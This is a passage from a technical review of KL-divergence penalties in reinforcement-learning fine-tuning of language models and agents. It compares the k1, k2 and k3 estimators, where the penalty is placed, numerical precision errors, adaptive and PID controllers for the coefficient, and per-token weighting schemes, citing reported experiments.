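k1 is correct on average, but individual values can be negative and they vary widely. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Under the policy's own samples r averages 1, so the addition leaves the mean unchanged, and it also makes every value at least zero. Here it reduces the standard deviation from 1.10 to 0.30. k2 is biased as a measurement. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, its average equals half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL divergence, which gives 0.73 in this example. The same paper notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1 and *DeepSeekMath* used k3.

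k3 does not always vary less. Suppose the policy has reduced an action's probability to 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5. On the rare occasions when the policy takes the action, r is 500 and k3 is 493, while the true divergence is only 0.69 nats. k1 is −6.2 on the same sample. A program that estimates the divergence from a few thousand tokens could miss the action entirely or greatly overstate its effect.

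The problem is worse when r is a ratio for a whole sequence, because k3 then exponentiates the sum of thousands of token log-ratios. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) has this problem because diffusion language models refine many tokens together and don't provide simple token-by-token probabilities. It uses k2, which grows only with the square of the log-ratio, and reports that the choice of estimator was crucial for stable learning in an experiment on Sudoku puzzles.

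### Adding the estimate to the reward or the loss

To reduce divergence, training needs a gradient as well as a measurement. A change in the weights affects the average estimate by altering both the estimate for each token and how often the policy writes that token. The correct gradient includes both effects, but the two usual implementations include only one each.

A program can subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward, treating the estimate as a fixed number. Reinforcement learning then makes tokens with high estimates rarer. This accounts for changes in how often tokens appear. Alternatively, the program can put the estimate in the *loss*, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, and differentiate the formula directly. This accounts for changes in each token's estimate but ignores changes in how often tokens are sampled. PPO-based RLHF normally puts the estimate in the reward,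 and GRPO popularised putting it in the loss.

The invoice example shows how much the choice of implementation matters. Let z be the log-odds of finishing at once. The true gradient of the reverse KL with respect to z is 0.55. It is positive because the agent is more likely to finish at once than the reference model is, so the penalty should lower z. The table compares this value with the average gradient from each implementation and gives the training results that Shah and colleagues report.

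| Estimator and place | Average gradient | What the gradient reduces | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.55 | Reverse KL of each token | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | Forward KL of each token | Stable |

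k1 works in the reward because the part of the gradient that this placement ignores is zero on average. Putting k1 in the loss keeps only that part. The penalty then has no average effect at any β, but it adds noise to every update.

k3 in the reward can push the policy the wrong way. Suppose the policy finishes at once with probability 0.01 and the reference model does so with probability 0.1. A penalty should make finishing more likely again. k1 is −2.3 for this action, which becomes a bonus when the program subtracts it from the reward. k3 is +6.7, which becomes a cost, so training makes the action rarer still. The advantage of never being negative is a serious fault here.

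k3 in the loss is the standard GRPO penalty. Its value estimates reverse KL, but Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient is that of forward KL, calculated token by token. The number on a developer's chart and the pressure on the policy therefore correspond to different divergences. Nor does the penalty minimise the forward KL of the whole trajectory, because the preceding text still comes from the policy and not from the reference model.

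*Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains models to trace their answers to retrieved documents, puts k2 in the loss because k2's gradient for a single token equals that of the true reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

Matching the gradient token by token is still not enough for a trajectory, because an early action can lead to situations in which the policy and the reference model disagree strongly. Suppose installing an unusual tool in turn 2 leads to ten turns of unusual commands. k1 in the reward discourages the installation, because reinforcement learning also attributes the later penalties to it. k2 and k3 in the loss penalise each token only for the divergence at its own position. This difference is likely to matter more for agents than for models that write one short reply.

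### What the experiments found

Shah and colleagues first checked the theory on a model of binary sequences small enough to calculate the true gradient. They ran 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only k1 in the reward gave a gradient with low bias, and k3 in the reward gave the largest bias.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

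The other two arrangements were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9%) than on the science questions (3.7%). Shah and colleagues also added the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Used this way, either estimator outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

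The comparison uses the same β in each arrangement, but the resulting divergence differs, so some of the gap may come from the strength of the constraint rather than its bias. Shah and colleagues found that forward KL from the starting model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while the policy's entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They could not explain the difference in performance from these measurements. Higher values of β reduced performance in both stable arrangements. In a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the model with no penalty did best.

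The result changed when the samples came from older versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and let sampling run ahead of training. Training became unstable without a KL penalty, but a small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilised it, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly on mathematics, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final model.

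These experiments favour k1 in the reward, and there is a good mathematical reason for the result. But they all used single replies of at most 4,096 tokens, so they did not test whether k1's advantage grows over 30 turns, where its noise also accumulates.

### A correction for samples from an older policy

k3 measures reverse KL correctly only if the tokens come from the current policy and not from an older sampling policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for the difference by multiplying k3 by a weight:

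corrected k3 = w · (r − 1 − ln r), where w = policy(token) / sampling policy(token)

A token that the current policy would write twice as often as the sampling policy counts twice.

The correction also repairs the gradient. The weight depends on the current policy, so differentiating the product produces an extra term. The parts that contain r cancel, which leaves

gradient of corrected k3 = w · k1 · gradient of ln policy(token)

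This is the gradient of the token's reverse KL. It differs from the ordinary k3 gradient even when the policy and the sampling policy are identical and w equals 1. In the invoice example, the average rises from 0.40 to the correct 0.55.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the change mainly by the behaviour of rare tokens. When the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, ordinary k3 in the loss pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of 499. The correction reduces this weight to 6.2 if the sample comes from the current policy. According to the report, the large, unbounded weights produce noisy updates, which accumulate and make training unstable.

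The corrected gradient, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls unbiased, is unbiased only for a single token given the text before it. The sampling policy also generated that text, which the correction does not account for. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a full correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, whereas GRPO uses only the current token's ratio.

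The full product is rarely usable over a long task. Xie and colleagues calculated such weights for a team of five models and measured the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. It was 41% of the batch after an update to one member, but only 4% after updates to four, when the largest single weight was 4,582. The token-level correction avoids this loss of data but introduces some bias.

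### Numerical errors

Even with a correct formula, rounding can make a program return the wrong KL divergence when two distributions are close, because the divergence is much smaller than the numbers the program subtracts to calculate it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, using the expression r − 1 − ln r, which has the same form as k3. At r = 1.0001, the correct value is about 0.000000005. But 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so r − ln r rounds to exactly 1 and the program returns zero.

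Yang and colleagues tested the KL functions of the machine-learning library PyTorch on 8.5 million inputs. For simple one-variable distributions with a true divergence near 10⁻⁷ nats, 86% of the 32-bit results were wrong by at least 1%. At much smaller divergences, about 30% were negative. With 16-bit numbers, the same problems began near 0.001 nats, which is close to the 0.002 nats per token in the 30-turn example.

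They also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two compressed copies of itself. For a copy that diverged by 0.0018 nats per token, PyTorch's standard 16-bit calculation gave an average that was 4.4% too low and negative values for 12% of tokens. For a closer copy, which diverged by 0.00045 nats per token, the average was 19% too low and 30% of tokens had negative values. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed the error in both averages.

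Calculating KL at higher precision cannot remove differences that arose when the model ran. Yang and colleagues ran the same weights token by token, as during sampling, and on the whole text at once, as during training. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the two runs diverged by 0.0011 nats per token. Over 6,000 tokens, this would add up to 6.6 nats even though the weights are identical. Mismatch between sampling and training software can therefore look like drift if a program takes the policy's probabilities from one and the reference model's from the other. The test used a single software framework, so the gap between two separate systems may differ.

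Reinforcement learning programs mostly avoid the errors in the KL calculation itself because they typically compute k1 and k3 from 32-bit log-probabilities. Yang and colleagues found these averages accurate to within 0.001% for divergences between 0.001 and 0.014 nats. They also found that rounding errors had no measurable effect on ordinary training that began some distance from the reference. But when they trained an exact copy of the target model with a KL loss alone, where the correct update is zero, rounding errors moved the copy away until its most likely token differed from the original's 13% of the time.

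PyTorch users who report negative divergences are often advised to replace them with zero. Yang and colleagues object that this hides the error without recovering the true value. For k1, it would also add an error, because negative values on individual tokens are a normal part of the estimate. In the invoice example, replacing them with zero would raise the average from 0.51 to 0.80 nats.

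## Adjusting the penalty coefficient during training

A developer who fixes the penalty coefficient β does not know before training how far the policy will move from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β end at quite different divergences. Adaptive rules, which act only during training, measure the divergence and change β in response, so the developer chooses a target divergence instead of a value for β.

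### Doubling and halving

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a simple rule of this kind as an alternative to PPO's clipping. Their penalty limits the size of each update, so it applies to KL(sampling policy‖new policy) and involves no reference model. After every update, the program measures this divergence, d, and compares it with a target:

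if d > 1.5 × target, double β

if d < target / 1.5, halve β

With a target of 0.01 nats, the penalty coefficient β doubles when the measured KL divergence is above 0.015 and halves when it is below about 0.0067. Between these bounds, β stays the same. The new value applies to the next update.

Schulman and colleagues wanted a rule like this because a single β rarely suits different problems, or even one whole training run. The rule corrects a bad starting value quickly. If β starts at 1 and should be about 100, seven doublings are enough. Schulman and colleagues found that the starting value made little difference in practice and that the results were not very sensitive to the rule's constants, 1.5 and 2.

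However, the adjustments to β are coarse. For small updates, doubling β roughly halves the best step, which cuts its divergence to about a quarter. A divergence of 0.016 would then fall to 0.004, the program would halve β, and the divergence would return to 0.016. Schulman and colleagues saw divergences far from the target only occasionally in their experiments. They also used a similar rule in one of their baselines to adjust the optimiser's step size instead of β.

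### Proportional control

Ziegler and colleagues applied a gentler rule to the reverse KL from the reference model:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + G · e)

G is the *gain*, which sets how strongly β responds to the error e. They used a gain of 0.1.

Suppose the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the measured value is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the KL divergence stays that high, β takes about 35 updates to double. The limit keeps one noisy batch from changing β much, but it also means that β rises by the same 2% at 60 nats as at 9.

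This was fast enough for the original experiments. The style tasks used 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changes once per batch, 35 changes take less than 2% of that run, but they would take more than a sixth of a run of 200 updates.

Later work kept the idea and changed the speed. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2, which allows β to double in 18 updates. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* asks for a starting coefficient, a target and a "horizon" that controls how aggressively β changes. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, removes the limit on the error and puts a minimum and maximum on β itself:

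new β = β · exp(α · (KL − target))

The table compares how the three rules respond to the same reading when the target is 6 nats, with α set to 0.1 for illustration.

| Reading (nats) | Doubling and halving | Ziegler and colleagues | *PowerGenie* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No change | −1.7% | −10% |
| 6.6 | No change | +1% | +6% |
| 10 | Doubles | +2% | +49% |
| 60 | Doubles | +2% | 221 times as large |

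The last entry explains why an exponential rule needs a maximum. A single faulty reading could otherwise make the penalty overwhelm the reward.

### Lagrangian updates and overshoot

The Lagrange multiplier that connects a penalty to a KL budget K also suggests an update rule:

new β = max(0, β + η · (KL − K))

β rises by a fixed amount, η, for each nat of KL divergence above the budget and falls by η for each nat below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is *integral control*, in which the response depends on the running total of past errors. Ziegler and colleagues' rule works in much the same way. They call it a "log-space proportional controller" because each step is proportional to the error, but the steps add up in the logarithm of β.

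Integral control tends to overshoot. Suppose a β of 0.07 would hold the policy at the target of 6 nats, and β has risen from 0.05 to 0.10 while the divergence was too high. When the divergence returns to 6, the error is zero and β stays at 0.10. That penalty is too strong, so the divergence keeps falling. β starts to fall only once the divergence is below 6, and under the rule of Ziegler and colleagues it needs at least 18 updates to reach 0.07. If the divergence is still below 6 by then, β keeps falling and the divergence later overshoots in the other direction.

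A similar problem occurs at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the divergence is zero and the controller lowers β by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to get near the target divergence, β will have dropped to 13% of its starting value. The penalty then does little to slow the policy as it reaches the target, and β needs about another 100 updates to recover.

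A policy may also never reach the target, because it can solve its training tasks with less divergence. β then shrinks towards zero. If the policy later learns to exploit an error in the reward, the penalty will for many updates be too weak to discourage it. A minimum value for β reduces this risk.

The coefficient β must grow in proportion to the rewards, so the additive rule needs a larger η when the rewards are larger, while the multiplicative rule can keep its settings. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this problem by rescaling the gradient of the penalty to match the gradient of the reward. Their learning curves were then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

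### PID control

*Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control* is a standard engineering method for reducing overshoot. It combines the present error, the running total of errors and the latest change. Stooke and colleagues used it on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Their penalty was on the cost of touching hazards, but the same formula can control a KL penalty:

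β = P · (KL − K) + I · (running total of KL − K) + D · (latest rise in KL)

The program replaces any negative value of the running total, the change in KL or β with zero. P, I and D are the three gains.

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.01. The divergence has just risen from 7 to 9, and the running total of the error is 10. Then β = 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.10. If the next reading is 6, the proportional and derivative terms become zero and β drops to 0.05. These two terms therefore raise the penalty only while the divergence is above the target or rising. Under integral control alone, the penalty starts to fall only after the divergence has dropped below the target.

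Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of their test environments when they used the ordinary Lagrangian update. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation. A much larger integral gain also removed it, but the robots then earned less reward because the penalty coefficient swung between extremes and disrupted learning. The derivative term prevented overshoot in one of the harder tasks, where the proportional and integral terms had not.

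*Saute RL* (2022), by contrast, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both methods earned the same average reward. PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost in the worst 1% of cases (at least 83 against 64). The advantage of PID control thus seems to depend on the task and the training algorithm, and neither study tested it on a KL penalty.

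### PID control in an agent that acts on images

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, used PID control to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images and videos. The agent can zoom in, outline or track an object, read text and find a moment in a video. Its reinforcement learning included a penalty on divergence from the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The controller aimed for a KL of 0.15 per token, inside a "corridor" from 0.10 to 0.20:

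new β = β · [1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · S + 0.10 · (e − previous e)]

Here e is the error divided by the target, and S is the running total of errors, limited to between −5 and 5. β stays between 0.001 and 100. The program smooths the KL readings before using them, which reduces noise but delays the response. It leaves out the last term for the first 100 steps, when sudden changes could distort the adjustment.

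A reading of 0.20 gives an error of 0.33, so the first term alone raises β by 10% per update. That is five times the maximum change allowed by Ziegler and colleagues' controller.

The formula also differs from the one Stooke and colleagues used because it gives the percentage change in β rather than β itself. Its first term therefore builds up over time, as an integral term does, and the running total, S, builds up twice. After six updates at 0.20, S equals 2. When the reading returns to 0.15, S still raises β by 10% per update, until readings below the target reduce it. The gains therefore need careful tuning. Zhou chose them to keep overshoot below 10% and to bring the divergence up to its target in under 200 steps.

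Zhou then trained the agent further on unlabelled test questions, using agreement among its own answers as the reward. In this phase the controller limited divergence from a moving average of the policy's weights. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% over 8,000 updates. The median KL was 0.16, and 95% of readings were at or below about 0.19. When Zhou removed KL control, divergence rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed.

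The ablation, which compares the controller with no control, is good evidence that this kind of self-training needs some limit, since a model that learns from its own votes can reinforce its own mistakes. But it does not show whether a constant β would have worked as well. Zhou also says that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional updates.

The controller also does not guarantee that the divergence stays in the corridor. Zhou says all the comparisons used the same corridor, yet a version trained on simple majority votes had a median KL of 0.22 and a 95th percentile of 0.29. The main version gave more weight to confident, well-supported answers and skipped uncertain questions. Its better training signal probably made the divergence easier to control.

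### Choosing a target for long tasks

Even with a controller, someone must still choose and tune the target. In one set of runs, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.33 nats per token. An agent that writes 6,000 tokens in an attempt would have only 0.0013 nats per token under the same 8-nat target. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 per token would allow 900 nats over 6,000 tokens.

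If the controller uses the total divergence of each trajectory, a change in the mix of tasks can also cause it to adjust β wrongly. Suppose short tasks produce 2 nats and long tasks 12, as in the earlier example of 5-turn and 30-turn attempts. A batch in which 40% of the attempts are long averages 6 nats, which matches the target. If the next batch happens to contain 70% long attempts, the average rises to 9 and the controller raises β, although the policy has not changed.

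The same thing happens more gradually when an agent learns to check its work and takes more turns. Total divergence rises with the length of the attempts, so the controller strengthens the penalty just as the agent is learning a useful habit. A per-token average avoids this problem but allows total divergence to grow with attempt length.

### Hard limits

A controller lets the policy exceed its divergence target while β catches up. The training program can instead cancel any update that goes too far, as Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *DICE* when fine-tuning teams of language models that solve problems together. Their program stops an update early if its divergence from the sampling policy passes a set target, and they report that values above 0.05 reliably signalled overshooting. It also rejects an update if divergence from the pretrained model exceeds a budget, for which they recommend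 0.3. After a rejection, it can collect more samples for problems with highly variable results to make the next update less noisy.

This rule either keeps or discards an update, so there is no β to adjust. The policy's objective in *DICE* contains no penalty on divergence from the pretrained model, so the policy can move away from that model without penalty while the divergence is below the limit. Above the limit, the program rejects the whole update.

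This can stall training. If the policy's KL divergence is 0.29 and moving further away still increases the reward, the program may reject one update after another. Each rejection wastes the trajectories collected for it, and nothing in the objective moves the policy back towards the pretrained model. More samples help if noise pushed the estimate over the limit, but not if the better policies lie beyond it.

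Xie, Zhou and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative recommendations. Their method for fine-tuning teams scored an average of 8.5 percentage points higher than other fine-tuning methods on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. It also changes many other parts of training, so this result does not measure the value of the limits. A hard limit may be most useful as a backstop for a slow controller, which cannot stop a sudden jump.

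### A decaying schedule

A schedule changes β according to the training step, without measuring KL. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) used one in *RETOOLSQL* to train an agent that turns questions into database queries. The agent has up to eight turns, in which it can run a draft query, inspect a column or search for stored values. They trained it with GRPO and penalised divergence from the initial model, setting β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

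The schedule removes the penalty after the early steps, whereas a feedback controller tends to raise β then, because divergence usually grows during training. Kakkar and colleagues wanted to protect the policy's randomness early on, when it still had to explore, and then let the policy move freely. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues could not have followed this schedule, because in 80 updates it can cut β to no less than a fifth of its starting value, and β never reaches zero.

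They compared training Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, with the schedule against training it with β fixed at zero. Accuracy was 2.09 points higher with the schedule when the model answered once with its most likely output, and 1.96 points higher with *self-consistency*, which samples 16 queries and takes the most common result.

| | Decaying β | β = 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
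| Entropy later in training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Course of training | Still improving after step 100 | Entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled |

The first difference amounts to about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, and Kakkar and colleagues give no error bars for it. But it is large compared with the total gain from training. With the schedule, reinforcement learning raised the small model's accuracy from 65.12% to 68.45%, a gain of 3.33 points. Without a penalty, the gain would have been about 1.2 points.

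Xu and colleagues' own algorithm did best with a β of zero, but they expected ordinary GRPO to depend more on the penalty. The *RETOOLSQL* result fits that expectation. Kakkar and colleagues had also adjusted GRPO's clipping to let unlikely tokens gain more probability, but entropy still collapsed without the penalty.

The experiment does not show that β needs to decline, because it did not include a constant β of 0.005 or 0.001. The benefit may come simply from having a penalty in the first 80 steps. The timing may also not suit other runs. With a smaller learning rate or harder tasks, the policy might still need protection at step 80, but a schedule cannot detect this.

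The effect may also be smaller in larger models. The 31-billion-parameter version began with an entropy of only 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training. Kakkar and colleagues say the schedule still gave the best course of training at that size, but there was much less randomness to preserve.

### Why constant coefficients returned

According to Lambert, common practice has moved back to a small constant β or to no reference penalty. TRL, a library for training language models, once included an adaptive controller, but its developers deleted it in a later rewrite. Another library, open-instruct, uses a constant β of 0.05.

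For agents, part of the reason is that the penalty can slow learning. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, an open-weight model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement. When Ivison and colleagues tried a small penalty on their terminal agents, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Their main difficulty was drift from the sampling policy, which more precise control of divergence from the reference model would not have solved. This drift gets worse with long trajectories, delayed samples and differences between sampling and training software.

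Changes in training methods have probably also made a constant β easier to choose. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the same β can work across tasks whose raw rewards differ in size. A controller also requires several settings instead of one: a KL target, at least one gain, and often limits on the error or on β.

A controller can also hide a fault. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. If a controller pushes the divergence back towards its target, the fault shows up as an unusual rise in β instead, and developers who plot only the KL will miss it.

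Controllers remain useful for fair comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues adopted theirs to compare runs at the same divergence. Zhou likewise matched the KL at about 0.15 when comparing reward designs, so that a design could not win merely by letting the policy move further.

The case that a controller produces a better policy than a well-tuned constant is much weaker. Schulman and colleagues compared the two on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1.

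| Method | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constant β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Doubling and halving | Targets of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 nats | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Clipping | Ranges of ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| No limit | | −0.39 |

The best controller beat the best constant by 0.02, which is too little to matter with so few runs. The controller was not clearly easier to tune either, since its scores varied by 0.06 over a tenfold range of targets, while the constant's varied by 0.03 as β went from 1 to 10. Both did far better than having no limit but worse than the best clipping setting. These were small networks controlling simulated robots, and the penalty was on divergence from the sampling policy, so the result may not carry over to language model agents. Still, it gives developers who have already found a good constant β little reason to replace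 it with a controller.

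## Varying the penalty by token, step and task

Controllers and schedules change β from one update to the next, but within an update every token pays the same price per nat. Several methods, all of which act during training, give each token its own coefficient instead:

penalty = Σ β(t) · KL(token t)

They differ in the signal that sets β(t).

### Why a single price is crude

Suppose the invoice agent writes 200 tokens in one turn. Most of them complete file names, close brackets or follow Python's syntax, and training has changed the distributions for 199 of them by only 0.0005 nats each. At the remaining token, the agent chooses between checking its output and finishing, and training has raised the probability of checking from 0.1 to 0.9. This choice adds 1.76 nats, about 95% of the turn's divergence, while the other 199 tokens add 0.10 in total.

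A uniform β therefore mostly penalizes the change that training was meant to produce. Raising β to protect the agent's syntax and factual knowledge also limits how much training can change its decisions. A lower β allows larger changes to those decisions but leaves syntax and knowledge with little protection.

If β depends on the situation s, the formula for the best policy applies to each token separately. The probability of an action a is proportional to

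reference(a) · exp( Q(a) / β(s) )

where Q(a) is the expected reward after taking the action, minus any later penalties. As β(s) approaches zero, the policy takes whichever action has the highest Q, however rarely the reference model would take it.

### The reference model's confidence

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken the penalty where the reference model is unsure:

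β(t) = β · Cᵖ, where C = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities, and H_max is its maximum possible value. C is 1 when the reference model assigns all the probability to one token and 0 when it assigns every token the same probability. The exponent p sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as C falls.

They tested the idea by training an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write out each step as it added numbers of up to seven digits, then using reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 48.8% of problems in which both numbers had eight digits. Its failures usually resulted from errors in a few characters. After copying seven digits, it had to write a comma and continue, but it often closed the bracket instead, which lost a digit, and it never recovered from this mistake.

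At these critical characters, C was on average 0.13 lower than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues set p to 150, so a difference of this size can turn the penalty almost completely off, even though the formula is smooth. The penalty shrinks to about a billionth of its full size for a token with C = 0.87, but stays at 86% for a token with C = 0.999.

The model learned faster with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one, under which the probability of the right character often rose and then fell back to where it had started. The advantage was less clear when Vassoyan and colleagues averaged nine runs for each of several exponents. Exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at 10,000, where even tokens that the reference model predicts with very high confidence lose nearly all of their penalty. The useful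 range depends on how confident the reference model is, so another model would need a different exponent.

The rule also doesn't help when the reference model is confidently wrong, because the full penalty then protects the mistake.

### Token entropy

Archer, a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, uses the policy's own uncertainty. Within each response it ranks the tokens by entropy and splits them at the 80th percentile:

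β(t) = 0 for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy

β(t) = 0.001 for the rest

An even choice between checking and finishing has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a token that the policy predicts with 99.9% confidence has about 0.008. In 1,024 responses to mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues found that the high-entropy tokens were mainly words that steer the reasoning, while most low-entropy tokens carried facts or completed a word. They rank tokens within each response because entropy varies widely between responses. With one threshold for a whole batch, as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response would count as uncertain.

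Archer also gives uncertain tokens a wider clipping range, ±0.5 instead of ±0.2. It raised Qwen3-4B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 67.1%, compared with 61.6% for GRPO. The GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and a different clipping range, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the selective penalty. A more informative ablation, on programming problems, kept uncertain tokens exempt from the penalty and varied β on the others.

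| β on low-entropy tokens | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6 |
| 0.001 | 29.4 |
| 0.005 | 26.2 |

Without any penalty, entropy dropped quickly and the model began to repeat itself. With the penalty at 0.005, it learned more slowly. So a small penalty on routine tokens seems to help, at least in this setting. Liu and colleagues also say that penalising all tokens equally slowed learning and lowered final performance, but the ablation did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the exemption.

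The signal comes from the policy, so a token's status can change as the policy learns. Once the agent is sure that it should check its output, that decision may drop out of the top 20%. If it does, the penalty returns and pulls the decision back towards the reference model. With the confidence rule of Vassoyan and colleagues, the weight for a given situation never changes, because the reference model is frozen.

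Entropy is also an imperfect guide to importance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, point out that punctuation can have high entropy, while words such as "but" can have very low entropy even when they mark a change of direction. They average entropy over a short window of tokens, and found that windows of four to eight tokens identified the important moments best. Their coefficient is

β(t) = β(difficulty) · ρ

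where ρ is below 1 inside high-entropy windows and equal to 1 elsewhere. Adding this penalty to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.7%.

### Covariance between probability and advantage

KL-Cov, introduced in 2025, looks for the tokens that do most to cause entropy collapse, the rapid loss of randomness that ends exploration. For each token in a batch, the training program calculates

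c(t) = (ln policy(token) − average) · (advantage − average)

A high value means that the token was likely and the attempt went well, or that the token was unlikely and the attempt went badly. In both cases the update concentrates probability on tokens the policy already prefers. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty, with β set to 1, only to the tokens with the highest values. These are 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

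At the start of training, the values averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 for the whole batch. The extreme values almost certainly come from rare tokens in failed attempts. With eight attempts per question, an advantage cannot be larger than about 2.6, so a value of 5.65 requires a log-probability more than 2 nats from the average. Tokens can be that far below the average but hardly ever that far above it, because most tokens are already likely. KL-Cov therefore mainly stops the policy from eliminating unusual choices too quickly after a failure.

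KL-Cov's penalty measures KL(sampling policy‖policy), unlike the penalties in Archer and *ARES*. It slows particular updates and does not hold the policy near the reference model. In tests by the same researchers, an ordinary reference penalty kept entropy stable but lowered performance. KL-Cov averaged 40.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.6% for GRPO, and 52.2% with the larger model, compared with 45.8%.

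Later comparisons suggest that preserving entropy does not fully explain such gains. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that KL-Cov had the best average score of the tested methods at 7 billion parameters but not at 3 billion, and that methods with higher entropy did not consistently score higher. With one method, entropy fell close to zero early in training, yet the model still solved 71.0% of a standard set of mathematics problems.

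Clip-Cov, a related method, drops a few high-covariance tokens from the update instead of penalising them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent training run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy in a band that drifted slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, after other attempts to control entropy had failed. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on the same mathematics problems within 400 steps and did not recover. By then the model was failing almost every problem it tried, so most updates contained no reward signal and no tokens for the method to act on.

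### Task difficulty

A penalty can also vary between questions. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) began by testing how a uniform penalty affects a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They trained it using GRPO, with and without a penalty on divergence from the starting model.

Without the penalty, the model learned faster and reached 64.1% on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, compared with 60.5% with the penalty and 57.8% before training. Its score later declined, while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general image benchmarks throughout. Hong and colleagues attribute both the later decline and the weaker general results to forgetting.

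Their solution loosens the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. Let d be the share of wrong answers among the eight that the model gives to a question. For each correct answer,

β(answer) = β · (1 − e^(e·(d − 1)))

where e is 2.718. Wrong answers keep the full β.

| Wrong answers out of 8 | Share of β applied to the correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.29 |

The reasoning is that a rare success on a hard question involves behavior the reference model seldom produces, and a full penalty would pull the policy away from that behavior just as the policy was learning it.

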